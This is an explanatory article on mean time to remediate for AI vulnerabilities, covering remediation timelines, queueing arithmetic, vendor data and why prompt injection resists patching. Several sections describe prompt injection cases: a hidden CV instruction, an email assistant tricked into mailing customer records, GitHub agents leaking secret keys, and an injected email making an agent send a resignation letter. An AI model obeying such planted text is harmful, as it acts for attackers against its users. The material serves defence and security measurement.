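# Mean time to remediate for AI vulnerabilities: why protection lags discovery and how to measure the gap

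## What AI vulnerabilities are and which intervals are measured

Mean time to remediate (MTTR) is the average time an organisation takes to repair a security weakness after someone finds it. The measure comes from ordinary software, where the vendor usually repairs a flaw by releasing a patch, which removes the flaw once customers install it. Security companies now also apply MTTR to AI vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that an attacker can use in an AI model or in the application or agent built on it. An agent is an AI system that acts through tools, for example by sending email or running code.

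Testers often find weaknesses in AI systems faster than anyone blocks or repairs them. CalypsoAI, an AI security company now owned by F5, writes in its post *Closing the Loop* (2025) that the time from detection to resolution stretches into weeks or months. The company gives no data and sells tools for shortening the delay, so the claim is more an industry impression than a measurement. Measuring the delay requires deciding what counts as an AI vulnerability and which two dates to subtract.

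### Three places where an AI system can be weak

Some AI vulnerabilities lie in the model's own behaviour. A large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots, writes by predicting the next fragment of text from everything before it. Its developers train it to refuse some requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets past the refusal. Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input, often in a document or email it reads, that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may comply. David C traces the problem to the design of LLMs, which receive instructions and data as one stream of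 text and enforce no boundary between them.

The application around the model can also be vulnerable, since developers may pass the model's output to other software without checking it or give the model more permissions than its job needs. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) cites a flaw in Langroid, a toolkit for building agents. An attacker could induce a Langroid agent to write a malicious expression into a query plan. The surrounding program then evaluated that expression, which could give the attacker control of the host machine. The attack requires the model to write the expression, but the dangerous step is the program running whatever the model wrote.

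Both rest on ordinary software, including the libraries that load model files, the web interfaces and the servers. Ma and colleagues give the example of Transformers, a widely used Hugging Face library, in which a crafted model file could run an attacker's code while the library was loading it. The attack works without any model output. Programmers knew about this type of flaw long before LLMs existed, and the maintainers can fix it as they would any other bug.

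Most public records of AI vulnerabilities describe flaws that can be exploited without a model acting. Ma and colleagues collected 2,888 vulnerability records for 230 open-source AI components. Five researchers reviewed the records by hand and kept 116 as relevant to LLM systems. In 41 of these, an LLM had to act for the attack to succeed, and the other 75 were conventional flaws in LLM software. The largest group among the 41 (20 cases) involved code or expressions that the model wrote and the application then executed. These counts are weak evidence of how common jailbreaks are, because the sample comes from vulnerability databases for open-source packages, where a jailbreak of a hosted chatbot would rarely appear. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, makes a similar distinction in a different set of records, with classes for non-AI flaws, flaws in the AI supply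 chain and adversarial attacks on AI.

Security people more often sort AI flaws by type of attack. The best-known list is the Top 10 for LLM Applications from OWASP (2026), a non-profit project on application security. Its categories, as given in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, include prompt injection, excessive agency (an AI system with too much freedom to act), improper output handling and supply chain risks. Location is more useful than type for studying delays, because it shows who must make the repair. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) mapped five documented attacks and found that attacks with the same OWASP label could sit in different layers of a system and need defences that do not overlap. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026)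 likewise groups 13 types of vulnerability by the component where they arise, partly because the literature uses attack names inconsistently.

Not everyone accepts that a model's behaviour can be a vulnerability. The main public catalogue of flaws is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives each listed flaw an identifier. The CVE Program's definition, which Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's *CVE criteria* reproduces, requires a weakness in the "computational logic" of software or hardware that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability when exploited. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* contends that jailbreaks and most other attacks on models fall outside this definition. It argues that the model is doing inference as designed and that every model is susceptible, so an identifier would not help users repair anything. It would instead assign the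 identifier to the application that exposed the model without proper controls. NVIDIA allows a possible exception for models deliberately poisoned during training, because the bad weights are a discrete object that people can track.

NVIDIA publishes its own models and so has a stake in the answer, but its point about repair is fair. The Common Weakness Enumeration, a companion list of weakness types, does have an entry for applications that build prompts without neutralising untrusted input. However, according to the notes to that entry in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, jailbreaking and indirect prompt injection may have a different root cause. The dispute affects anyone measuring delay because a flaw without an identifier has no entry in the main catalogue, so outsiders have no dates there to work with.

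Flaws that AI systems find in ordinary software are not AI vulnerabilities. When an LLM discovers a memory error in a browser, the browser's vendor patches it like any other browser flaw. *SoK* (2026), a study of what LLMs can do in software vulnerability research, draws on public trackers of such discoveries. These trackers provide evidence about faster discovery.

### From introduction to disclosure

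In an invented example, a company runs an assistant that answers customers' email. On 1 March the developers give the assistant permission to send out customer records, which introduces the flaw. On 10 March a tester discovers that hidden text in an incoming message makes the assistant mail records to a stranger. She reports it, and the security team opens a ticket on 12 March. The team then triages the report by confirming the problem, checking that it is not a duplicate and deciding how urgent it is. A vulnerability that has passed triage and entered the records is called a finding.

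On 24 March the team switches on a filter that detects the hidden text and close variants. The known attack no longer works, but the assistant still has its excessive permission. On 30 April the developers deploy a redesign that limits the assistant, while it reads a message, to what the sender could do. David C relays this rule from a public exchange between two practitioners. The tester repeats the attack and its variants, and the retest passes on 7 May. Disclosure, the publication of the flaw, would come last, if the company publishes at all.

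That gives nine events: introduced, discovered, reported, triaged, mitigated, fixed, deployed, retested, disclosed. In the March case, the fix and its deployment fall on the same day because one company does both. With a shared library, the two dates differ because the maintainers release a corrected version and every company that uses the library then has to install it.

| Interval | From | To | March finding |
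|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detection | Introduction | Discovery | 9 days |
| Reporting delay | Discovery | Ticket | 2 days |
| Time to protection | Discovery | First deployed measure that blocks the known attack | 14 days |
| Time under mitigation only | Block | Deployed fix | 37 days |
| Ticket to fix | Ticket | Deployed fix | 49 days |
| Time to fix | Discovery | Deployed fix | 51 days |
| Time to verified fix | Discovery | Passed retest | 58 days |
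| Lifetime of the flaw | Introduction | Deployed fix | 60 days |

A company could report 14, 49, 51, 58 or 60 days as its "time to remediate" and find someone's usage to support it.

Intervals that involve an outside vendor have other names. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, take several from a 2015 framework called Vulnerability Timeline and Exposure Metrics. Vendor response time runs from the day someone informs the vendor to the day the vendor acknowledges the report. Time to patch runs from the day the vendor is informed to the vendor's solution, and total time to patch runs from discovery to that solution. An organisation's time of exposure runs from when the solution exists to when the organisation has installed it. Trend Micro measures roughly the same interval for Windows updates but calls it "mean time to patch", which starts and ends at different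 points from the framework's "time to patch".

The start of an interval can also be hard to determine. SANS, a security training organisation, counts mean time to detect from the day a vulnerability becomes public or the day the affected machine joins the network. An unpublished flaw, like the one in the email assistant, has no publication date. The discovery date also depends on whose discovery is counted, since an attacker may have known of the flaw before the tester did.

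Events usually follow a conventional order. Under coordinated disclosure, a finder tells the vendor first and publishes after a fix or an agreed period. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from CERT/CC, a centre that mediates between finders and vendors, gives the order as discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. Public awareness comes before deployment because customers must hear of a patch before they can install it. CERT/CC also notes that phases may occur out of order or recur, as when each recipient of a report validates it separately.

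For ordinary software, *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) reports that in 77.56% of cases the public learned of a flaw only after the vendor had a fix. In *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects*, Sridharkumar, Al Hajj Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) examined 94 flaws with unusually long delays. Six were patched after public disclosure, and developers had patched another six an average of 331 days before anyone reported them. The interval from report to patch would be negative for those last six, so including them in an average would make remediation look faster than it was.

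Outsiders can seldom compute the intervals. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy examined 3,758 vulnerabilities in software generally for which they had evidence of exploitation. They found a disclosure date for 98% and evidence of a patch for 15.7%, but no dates on which vendors received or acknowledged a report. All but one of the 362 discovery dates in their data were the dates on which Red Hat, a software distributor, learned of the flaw. They recommend that every measure have exactly one start and one end, because values can't be compared if the start varies from case to case. Most of the figures that companies publish about themselves therefore have to be read together with their definitions, where the companies give any.

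### Mitigation and fix

In the March case, 37 days passed between the mitigation and the fix. A mitigation makes an attack harder or blocks it while the flaw remains, whereas a fix removes the flaw. The filter of 24 March is a mitigation, specifically a guardrail, which is a filter or classifier outside the model that checks the model's inputs, outputs or actions while it runs. An attacker may get past the filter by rewording the hidden text. David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases because an attacker can rephrase them in endless ways. The redesign of 30 April is a fix. It leaves the model as easy to fool as before but removes the excessive permission, so a successful injection no longer gives a stranger access to other people's records.

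Official usage is less strict. The security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives two definitions of *remediation*. The first, from a 2015 glossary for national security systems, is "the act of mitigating a vulnerability or a threat", which makes remediation and mitigation the same thing. The second, from NIST's guidance on vulnerability disclosure, is "the neutralization or elimination of a vulnerability or the likelihood of its exploitation". That guidance also supplies one of the glossary's definitions of *mitigation*, a "temporary reduction or lessening" of a vulnerability's impact or of the likelihood of exploitation. The guidance therefore distinguishes the two terms by how complete and how lasting the effect is. Under its definition of remediation, a filter that permanently stopped every version of an attack could count, even if the flaw remained.

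Sources disagree on whether mitigation counts as remediation. Cymulate's *Top 10 Vulnerability Management Metrics for Effective Reporting* defines MTTR as the average time to "fix or mitigate", so the March finding would count as remediated on 24 March. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026), a preprint about software in general, counts a finding as remediated only when the flaw is absent from the shipped product, and would list mitigated findings separately. Keeping time to protection and time to fix as separate figures avoids choosing between these definitions and loses no information.

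A flaw in a model's behaviour complicates the second figure, because there may be no faulty line of code to remove. In such cases, a fix can only mean a change that brings the attack success rate, the fraction of attempts with a given attack that succeed, below a stated threshold. The retest then has to estimate that rate from a sample of attempts. CalypsoAI observes that a generative model can behave safely 99 times and fail on the hundredth. If an attack succeeds in 1% of attempts and the attempts are independent, a retest of 20 attempts will show no successful attack about 82% of the time (0.99^20). A tester would need about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A retest date for an AI finding therefore means little without the number of attempts and the threshold.

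### The formula for mean time to remediate

The arithmetic of MTTR is simple:

MTTR = sum of (end date − start date) over all remediated findings ÷ number of remediated findings

Tenable's *Mean time to remediate (MTTR)* gives the example of a team that resolves 20 vulnerabilities in 200 hours, for an average of 10 hours each. If the 200 hours are working time, the average measures effort, and a finding that took 10 hours of work may still have waited two months for someone to start. SecPod's *What Is MTTR and How Does Mean Time to Remediate Work* more clearly defines MTTR as elapsed time and measures it from confirmation of the finding to technical verification of the repair. Its five example findings took 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 days, so the mean is 6 days.

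Suppose the March finding joins those five, and the team confirmed it when it opened the ticket. Under SecPod's convention, the finding adds 56 days to the total, from 12 March to 7 May, and the mean rises to 14.3 days. If the team instead stopped counting at the block, the finding would add only 12 days and the mean would be 7 days, even though the assistant, the attack and the repair work were the same.

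Mean time to remediate also depends on the unit of counting. SecPod advises counting each affected machine, so that one flaw on ten servers makes ten remediation tasks. By the same rule, a prompt injection that works against ten applications built on one model would count ten times, and a single change to the model could close all ten on one day. Cisco's *How is Mean Time to Remediate Calculated?* subtracts the date found from the date closed and includes only closed vulnerabilities, which leaves out findings that are still open and those whose risk the organisation has decided to accept. Empirical Security's *Remediation Half‑Life* adds that the average can shift depending on how the start time is defined and which findings a team closes first.

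### Four views of the delay

Companies that sell automated repair, such as CalypsoAI, tend to argue that findings wait in queues because testing turns up more than staff can work through, and that the solution is to speed up every step after discovery. Researchers and government specialists such as David C tend to think that many AI flaws have no patch, so an organisation can reduce the risk but may never eliminate the flaw. Sellers of guardrails, and teams that have to keep a live system running, tend to prefer blocking the attack first and repairing the flaw later. Analysts of security metrics, including Sistany and Empirical Security, tend to think that average repair time is misleading, because a team can improve it by closing the easy findings and leaving the hard ones open.

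## The case that findings wait in queues

A ticket spends most of its life waiting for someone to work on it, and people who think the delay is organisational argue that AI findings wait in the same way. If they are right, a company could repair its AI systems much sooner without getting better at writing fixes. CalypsoAI describes staff who sift alerts, assign owners and design fixes by hand, and its parent company, F5, also blames manual workflows, ticket queues and code changes. Cobalt, a company that runs penetration tests (authorised attacks on a client's systems to find weaknesses), has five years of data on how long its clients take. All three have a commercial interest, since F5 and CalypsoAI sell automated remediation and Cobalt sells the tests, but academic researchers have documented similar waits in ordinary software.

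### The path of a ticket

Suppose the 51 days it took to fix the email assistant in the March example went like this:

| Step | Dates | Elapsed | Work | What the finding waits for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert becomes a ticket | 10–12 March | 2 days | 1 hour | Someone to read the tester's report |
| Search for an owner | 12–20 March | 8 days | 1 hour | A team that accepts the job |
| Severity rating | 20–23 March | 3 days | 4 hours | Agreement on how bad the flaw is |
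| Place in a development cycle | 23 March–6 April | 14 days | None | The current cycle to end |
| Writing the redesign | 6–10 April | 4 days | 4 days | Nothing |
| Regression test | 10–17 April | 7 days | 1 day | A free test environment |
| Change approval | 17–28 April | 11 days | 1 hour | The approvers' next meeting |
| Release | 28–30 April | 2 days | 1 hour | A permitted release window |

Of the 51 days, the work takes six eight-hour days, and the finding waits for the other 45. A tool that wrote the redesign in a minute would save four days.

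Each wait has a sensible reason. Product teams plan their work in cycles of a few weeks, so a finding that misses one planning meeting waits for the next, where it competes with new features. Regression tests, which check that a change has not broken something that used to work, take longer with a language model because its output varies and testers have to repeat each case. Companies require change approval because careless changes to live systems cause outages.

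The dates are invented, but Dissanayake, Zahedi and colleagues recorded real waits of these kinds in *Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management* (2022). They studied an Australian state health agency with 1,500 servers and the American company it paid to patch them. In meeting records from October 2016 to May 2021, they found that 132 of 232 closed tasks had overrun the agency's time limits. Of the 417 causes they identified, poor coordination was the most common (24.9%), followed by late information from another party (16.8%). Deployment accounted for 54% of the delays.

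Individual entries in the records show the delays more clearly than the percentages do. On 10 May, staff suggested moving one server's patching to a different hour, and on 14 June they were still waiting for the business to answer. A change freeze, a period when nobody may alter live systems, ran from 15 November to 3 December and forced one hospital's patching out of its normal slot. A browser upgrade planned for one week took 11 months, some of it spent getting a price quote approved.

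These were ordinary software flaws, and the teams were mainly installing patches that vendors had already written, so the difficulty of writing a fix explains little of the delay. Better coordination would not have removed all of the delay, because some of the causes were technical, such as faulty patches and old medical software that nobody could safely upgrade. The evidence also comes from only two organisations in one sector, which is too few to support general claims.

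Severity ratings move urgent findings ahead of the rest only if people act on them. In *Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem*, Stucke (2026) tested how well priority labels separated fast repairs from slow ones in public records of ordinary software. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the labels scored 0.505 for issues at Apache, a group of open-source projects. They scored 0.643 at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and 0.785 for security updates at Red Hat. Stucke suggests that labels matter more where the process is stricter, but notes that the three organisations differ in many other ways.

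### Findings without an owner

AI findings probably differ most from ordinary ones in the search for an owner. The security team received the report about the email assistant but does not maintain the assistant's code. The machine-learning team chose the model and wrote its instructions. The product team gave the assistant permission to send records. The supplier trained the model that follows instructions in hidden text. Each could reasonably say that the repair belongs to someone else, and all four might have to change something before the assistant is safe.

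HiddenLayer (2026), an AI security company, surveyed 250 IT and security leaders and found that 73% reported internal conflict over who owns AI security controls. The question was about controls rather than individual findings, so the figure doesn't show how many days such conflict adds to remediation. For security findings in general, Seemplicity's *Why AI Alone Isn't Improving Vulnerability Remediation* reports that 59% of organisations settle ownership through coordination between teams, which Seemplicity sells software to manage.

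Passing the finding to the model's supplier can fail at the first step. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' disclosure policies, found no reporting channel for 96 vendors, not even a security email address, though the researchers caution that they may have missed some. Another seven vendors explicitly refused reports of AI vulnerabilities. A further 49 used bug bounty platforms, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, but had not updated their own policies for AI. The platforms had added a field for AI vulnerabilities, so a finder could submit a report without knowing whether the vendor would consider it in scope.

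A missing procedure causes delay even when the owner is clear. The health agency in Dissanayake and colleagues' study had a monthly routine for server patches, with two days to collect them, a week to assess, a week to test and two weeks to deploy. Teams often overran these limits, but they knew what the next step was. A company that has never repaired a prompt injection has to decide during the repair who tests the change, how many attempts count as a pass and whether editing the model's instructions needs the same approval as editing code. According to Seemplicity, 43% of organisations call their process for handling security exposures inconsistent, ad hoc or reactive, and that figure covers ordinary flaws, which they have handled for years.

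Lack of staff makes all of this worse. Bozdemir (2025), in *AI Security Findings Are Growing Faster Than Teams Can Fix Them*, reports that valid AI vulnerability reports on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, rose 210% in a year. In a survey of 99 HackerOne customers, 38% lacked the in-house resources to manage AI risk. The number of researchers working on AI targets also doubled over the year, so the rise in reports doesn't mean the systems became three times as weak, but teams still have more reports to process.

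### The arithmetic of a growing queue

Suppose a company starts with no open findings, receives 40 a month and closes 25. The backlog grows by 15 a month and reaches 90 after six months. If the team handles findings in the order they arrive, a new one then has 90 ahead of it and waits 90 ÷ 25 = 3.6 months. A finding that arrives after a year waits 7.2 months, even though the team's pace and the difficulty of repairs haven't changed.

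The company's own statistics would look much better than this. By the end of month six, the team has closed 150 findings, all of which arrived in the first three and three-quarter months, when the queue was shorter. They waited just over a month on average. A manager who read only that average would not know that the next finding to arrive will wait more than three times as long.

Little's law gives a quick way to estimate waiting times without tracking individual tickets. John Little proved it in 1961, and it takes the form

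L = λW

where L is the average number of items in the system, λ is the average number arriving per unit of time, and W is the average time an item spends there. Little and Graves (2008), in *Little's Law*, give the example of a student who receives 50 messages a day that need an answer and has 150 in her inbox on average. She takes 150 ÷ 50 = 3 days to reply. The result holds whatever order she answers them in and however many people help her.

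Little's law holds only for a queue that is stable over the period in question. Arrivals and departures must balance, so that the backlog isn't growing, and the average age of the waiting items must not be rising. The company with 40 arrivals and 25 closures fails the first condition. Dividing its backlog by arrivals gives 2.25 months and dividing by closures gives 3.6, whereas in a stable queue the two answers would match. The 3.6 months doesn't rely on Little's law, because it is just the number of tickets ahead divided by the rate at which they close.

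A backlog can stay the same size and still violate the age condition. Little and Graves imagine a shop that always stocks 100 dolls and sells two a week, so by the law a doll should stay for 50 weeks. One in ten dolls arrives wearing a mauve hat, and hardly anyone buys those. After five years, about half the stock has mauve hats, and those dolls keep getting older while the others sell faster than the formula predicts. A security team that closes easy findings and leaves the hard ones open would produce the same pattern. It could report a backlog of 90 every month while its oldest findings were nearly three years old.

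Real queues of vulnerabilities rarely meet these conditions. *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* (2026), which models an organisation's open flaws as a queue, treats both arrivals and repairs as inherently non-stationary, meaning their statistical behaviour changes over time. Stucke estimated that 94% of Apache's issues, and nearly all of those for Mozilla's core software, entered queues where work was arriving at least as fast as people completed it. Issues in these overloaded queues took about three times as long to resolve as issues in shrinking queues. The Apache and Mozilla samples include software issues of all kinds, not just security flaws, and projects with growing queues may differ from others in ways that also slow repairs.

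More capacity helps a growing queue more than careful sorting does. If the company in the example raised its closures to 40 a month, the backlog would stop growing but stay at 90, and a new finding would wait 2.25 months. At 55 a month, the team would clear the backlog in six months. Stucke found two cases in which an overloaded Apache queue began to shrink, and resolution times in those cases were 90 to 116 days shorter than predicted from the comparison queues. Two cases are too few to show how much the change in the queue contributed.

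Sorting by severity does protect the urgent work. If 10 of the 40 monthly findings are critical, a team that takes those first can handle them all soon after they arrive. It then has room for 15 of the other 30, so the backlog still grows by 15 less serious findings a month. Stucke replayed the historical records with the most severe issues first and the same total capacity, and estimated that critical issues would have waited 227 days less at Apache and 59 days less at Mozilla.

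That benefit depends on the ratings being right, and overload may make them worse. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, models the quality of triage as

Q = 1 ÷ (1 + γ(load − 1))

whenever the load, which is arrivals divided by triage capacity, exceeds 1. The constant γ sets how badly the raters cope with overload. With γ at 1, a team that can triage 25 findings a month and receives 40 has a load of 1.6, and Q falls from 1 to about 0.63. Dangerous findings then sit behind trivial ones. Faghani assumed this formula for a simulation and did not fit it to records of real teams, so the direction is plausible but the size of the effect is unknown.

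Organisations also can't always move staff to the teams with a backlog. A company's web developers may be idle while its machine-learning team is overloaded, but they cannot take over that team's work. Stucke modelled what would happen if teams in five organisations lent up to a quarter of their capacity to other teams whose work they had shown they could do. The share of critical work that the organisations could keep up with rose by between 0 and 85.3 percentage points. Some organisations had nobody with both the skill and the time to help.

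### Faster fixes and the slowest step

A process with several steps can't finish more findings than its slowest step lets through. Suppose the company can write 60 fixes a month, test 45 and approve 25. It closes 25 findings a month. If a tool doubled the number of fixes written to 120, the company would still close 25, and the extra fixes would wait for testing and approval.

If writing fixes were the slow step instead, at 25 a month, and the company could test 45 and approve 60, the same doubling would let it write 50 fixes a month. Testing would then limit it to 45, which is enough to keep up with 40 arrivals. The organisational argument therefore supports buying a fix-writing tool only where someone has checked that writing fixes is the slow step.

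The available evidence suggests that findings often wait in queues even when parts of the process are automated. Seemplicity reports that 66% of organisations have mostly or fully automated the routing of findings into ticketing systems, yet coordination remains the biggest source of friction. It also says that 88% use AI to manage exposures, mostly to rank and analyse findings, while 61% say that more than a quarter of their findings remain unresolved. SRLabs, a security consultancy, argues that security work can move only as fast as people can verify it, however quickly machines generate the material. The approval step also varies widely between settings. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, notes that a modern cloud team may patch within hours, while a team with an old, manually installed application may need months, and that some factories cannot patch at all without stopping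 production.

### What Cobalt found about deadlines and speed

If organisations cause much of the delay, some should repair similar flaws far faster than others. Cobalt's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) has data on this from more than 16,500 penetration tests at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years. Cobalt anonymised the records, and the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, analysed them. The report also draws on a double-blind survey of 450 security professionals, half leaders and half practitioners.

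Cobalt measures speed by half-life, the number of days an organisation takes to repair half of its findings, counting those it has not yet repaired. For high-risk findings, the half-life was 10 days in the best tenth of organisations and 249 days in the worst tenth. These figures cover all the systems Cobalt tests, not only AI applications. Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026), the analysts' own summary, adds that the fast and slow groups started with about the same share of high-risk issues, so the gap opened after the testers delivered their results.

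That detail is the report's best evidence for the organisational view, because it makes it less likely that the slow organisations simply had more serious problems. Their problems may still have been harder to fix, since two findings can carry the same risk rating when one needs a changed setting and the other needs a supplier to retrain a model. Cobalt also sorted the organisations by the same outcome it then compared, so the two ends of the ranking were bound to look far apart. Even so, difficulty would have to vary a lot to explain all of a 25-fold difference.

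The survey suggests that executives may be unaware of the queue. 57% of executives said their organisation consistently meets its remediation deadlines, but only 15% of practitioners agreed. In Cobalt's *Top 15 Statistics from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* (2026), 77% of practitioners but 37% of executives said that meeting the deadlines was a struggle. Cobalt does not describe the executives and practitioners as pairs from the same companies, so part of the difference could come from who answered. The repair records support the practitioners' view, since the median organisation took 39 days to resolve high-risk findings and organisations often set a target of seven. Executives who believe the deadlines are being met have little reason to pay for more testers or more frequent approval meetings.

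Cobalt also reports that organisations with continuous testing programmes are 4.5 times as likely as others to resolve critical findings within three days. Its *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* attributes the difference to structure rather than money. But Cobalt sells continuous testing, and well-run companies may be more likely to buy it. Cobalt also gives a different explanation for AI findings. In *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, its chief technology officer, Gunter Ollmann, says clients repair a low share of these findings largely because of problems inside the models, which clients often cannot fix themselves.

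### Automatic remediation

F5 and CalypsoAI want software to do the work between discovery and approval. F5 announced a product for this, AI Remediate, in March 2026. F5's testing tool first attacks a customer's AI application and records the prompts that succeed. According to Coder Legion's *F5 AI Remediate Closes the Gap* (2026), an interview with F5's Jimmy White, a team of AI agents then drafts a guardrail against those prompts, tests it and revises it until it reaches 90% efficacy. A person reviews the result and decides whether to switch it on. Palo Alto Networks' *Remediation Recommendations for AI Red Teaming Risk Assessment* describes a similar feature, which turns the results of attack tests into recommended security policies.

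F5 (2026) gives the example of a shipping company whose AI system quotes prices and books cargo. Testers find that users can manipulate it into advising on how to hide illegal routes. Staff would normally draft, adjust and retest each guardrail by hand, which can take hours or days. White argues that the hard part is expertise. A pharmaceutical company might need to block certain compounds in Europe but not in the United States, and few security teams include someone who knows both the chemistry and the law. He says the tool handles simple cases in under a minute and complex ones in under an hour, while complex cases take days by hand. These figures come from the seller's product launch and have not been independently tested.

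F5 says the tool reduces mean time to remediate. In the March example, it would have shortened the 14-day time to protection but left the 51-day time to fix unchanged. The tool also avoids much of the queue, because a guardrail does not have to be scheduled into the product team's development cycle.

The main objection is that an automatic system may overcorrect, and CalypsoAI itself warns that automation might do this or introduce new problems. A rule that blocks every email containing the word "records" would stop the March attack, but it would also block many ordinary business emails. Even a filter that wrongly stops only 0.5% of legitimate messages would block 500 a day out of 100,000. White says that F5 chose the 90% threshold partly because a stricter one would start to block legitimate traffic.

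F5 replies that a person approves every guardrail before it takes effect and can read and edit the rules. This is a reasonable safeguard if the reviewer can see how much legitimate traffic and how many attacks each rule would stop, and has time to check. But it also means that fixes must still wait for a person. If the tool drafts 40 guardrails a month and the reviewer can examine 25 properly, the backlog again grows by 15 a month, now at the review stage. The reviewer could keep up by approving guardrails without much scrutiny. SRLabs expects something like this when output grows faster than verification, with teams aiming to close items instead of reducing risk.

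## The case that many AI flaws have no patch

Extra staff and quicker approvals shorten the wait for a repair only when somebody knows how to make it. Many security researchers argue that prompt injection and jailbreaks have no known repair. If they are right, the 45 days that the email assistant's ticket spent waiting matter less than they seem to, because a company with no queue would still have a model that sometimes follows instructions from strangers. The company could make the attack rarer or less harmful, but it could not set a date for fixing the model itself.

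### Why the repair for SQL injection does not carry over

David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack on databases. A website asks for a surname and pastes the answer into a database command. An attacker types part of a command instead, and the database runs it. Programmers fix this with a parameterised query, which sends the command with a placeholder for the surname and the surname separately. The database then never reads the surname as a command, whatever the attacker types, and a developer can confirm the fix by reading the code.

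An LLM has no built-in separation between instructions and data. When an email assistant handles a customer's message, its software joins the developers' instructions to the customer's text and splits the result into short fragments called tokens. Developers can label the customer's text as data, and suppliers can train the model to treat labelled text that way. But the label is also made of tokens, and the training produces only a tendency learned from examples, so an attacker can succeed by finding text for which that tendency is too weak.

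David C calls an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C thinks an LLM will stay confusable, and that an organisation that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be using an LLM for the wrong job.

His argument concerns how current models work and is not a proof. He writes that there is a good chance nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as fully as SQL injection, which leaves open the possibility that a different kind of model would allow it. Even without a complete fix, successful attacks could become less common. The history of SQL injection also suggests that the lack of a complete fix is not the only reason protection is slow. SQL injection has a complete fix, yet by his account attacks peaked around 2010, more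 than ten years after the flaw was first described, and it took another decade of breaches before better defaults made them rare.

OpenAI holds much the same position. It sells a browser agent, part of ChatGPT Atlas, that clicks and types on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) calls prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and likens it to online scams. The company has a commercial reason to claim the opposite, which makes the admission somewhat more credible, although it also lowers the standard to which customers can hold OpenAI. Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security and an OWASP contributor, gave a similar assessment at a London trade conference in June 2026. He called prompt injection an unsolved architectural problem, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP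 Researcher Warns* (2026).

### Repairs at five layers

Three vendors responded differently to the same weakness, which security engineer Aonan Guan made public in April 2026. He and researchers from Johns Hopkins University had tested three AI agents that work on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) describes how an outsider could put instructions in the title of a proposed code change or in a problem report. The agent read the text as part of its task and then published the project's secret keys where the outsider could collect them. Google changed the system prompt, Anthropic blocked one command, and GitHub called the weakness a known limitation of its architecture.

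The possible repairs differ in who can make them and what they cost. The times below are rough estimates, not measurements.

| Repair | Who can make it | Time | What it may break | Does it remove the flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed system prompt | Application developer | Hours to days | Legitimate requests that resemble attacks | No |
| New filter | Application developer or security team | Minutes to days | Legitimate messages that it stops by mistake | No |
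| Further training | Whoever controls the model | Weeks to months | Behaviour that applications relied on | No, but attacks succeed less often |
| Reduced permissions | Application owner | Hours for a setting, weeks if the product must change | Features that need the permission | It removes the harmful action and leaves the model confusable |
| Redesigned architecture | Application developer or maker of the agent software | Months or longer | Tasks that need a free choice of action | Only for actions that the design rules out |

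The system prompt is the standing instruction a developer places before every conversation. Guan told SecurityWeek (*Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*) that Google had added "guardrail prompts" to Gemini's. The agent kept the same tools, so he thought the attack scenario had not changed. Extra wording can help, and David C cites Microsoft research in which marking the untrusted text made injection harder. However, the added instructions are part of the same input as the attacker's text. A prompt that tells the email assistant to ignore requests inside messages may also make it ignore a customer who asks for a reply by Friday.

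A filter does not change the model or its instructions, so any attack that gets past it is as likely to work as it was before. A security team can write a filter by hand in hours or days, or sooner with a tool like F5's.

Further training changes the model itself. For Atlas, OpenAI first used reinforcement learning to train a second LLM to attack the browser agent, rewarding it for successful attacks. The attacker proposes an injection, and a simulator runs the agent against it and returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the injection over several rounds. In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email containing an injection in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. OpenAI trains the agent against the attacks that succeed and has released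 one version trained this way to all Atlas users.

OpenAI calls this a rapid response loop but does not say how many days it takes. It also acknowledges that deterministic guarantees, which would hold for every input, are hard to give for prompt injection. A retrained model may also behave differently on ordinary tasks, so companies that built products on the old version need to run regression tests.

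Reduced permissions limit what a fooled model can do. Anthropic stopped its agent from using `ps`, a command that lists running programs and in this case exposed their keys. Guan says another command still gives an attacker the same information, though he told SecurityWeek that he had not attempted a full bypass. He recommends allowing an agent only the few tools it needs.

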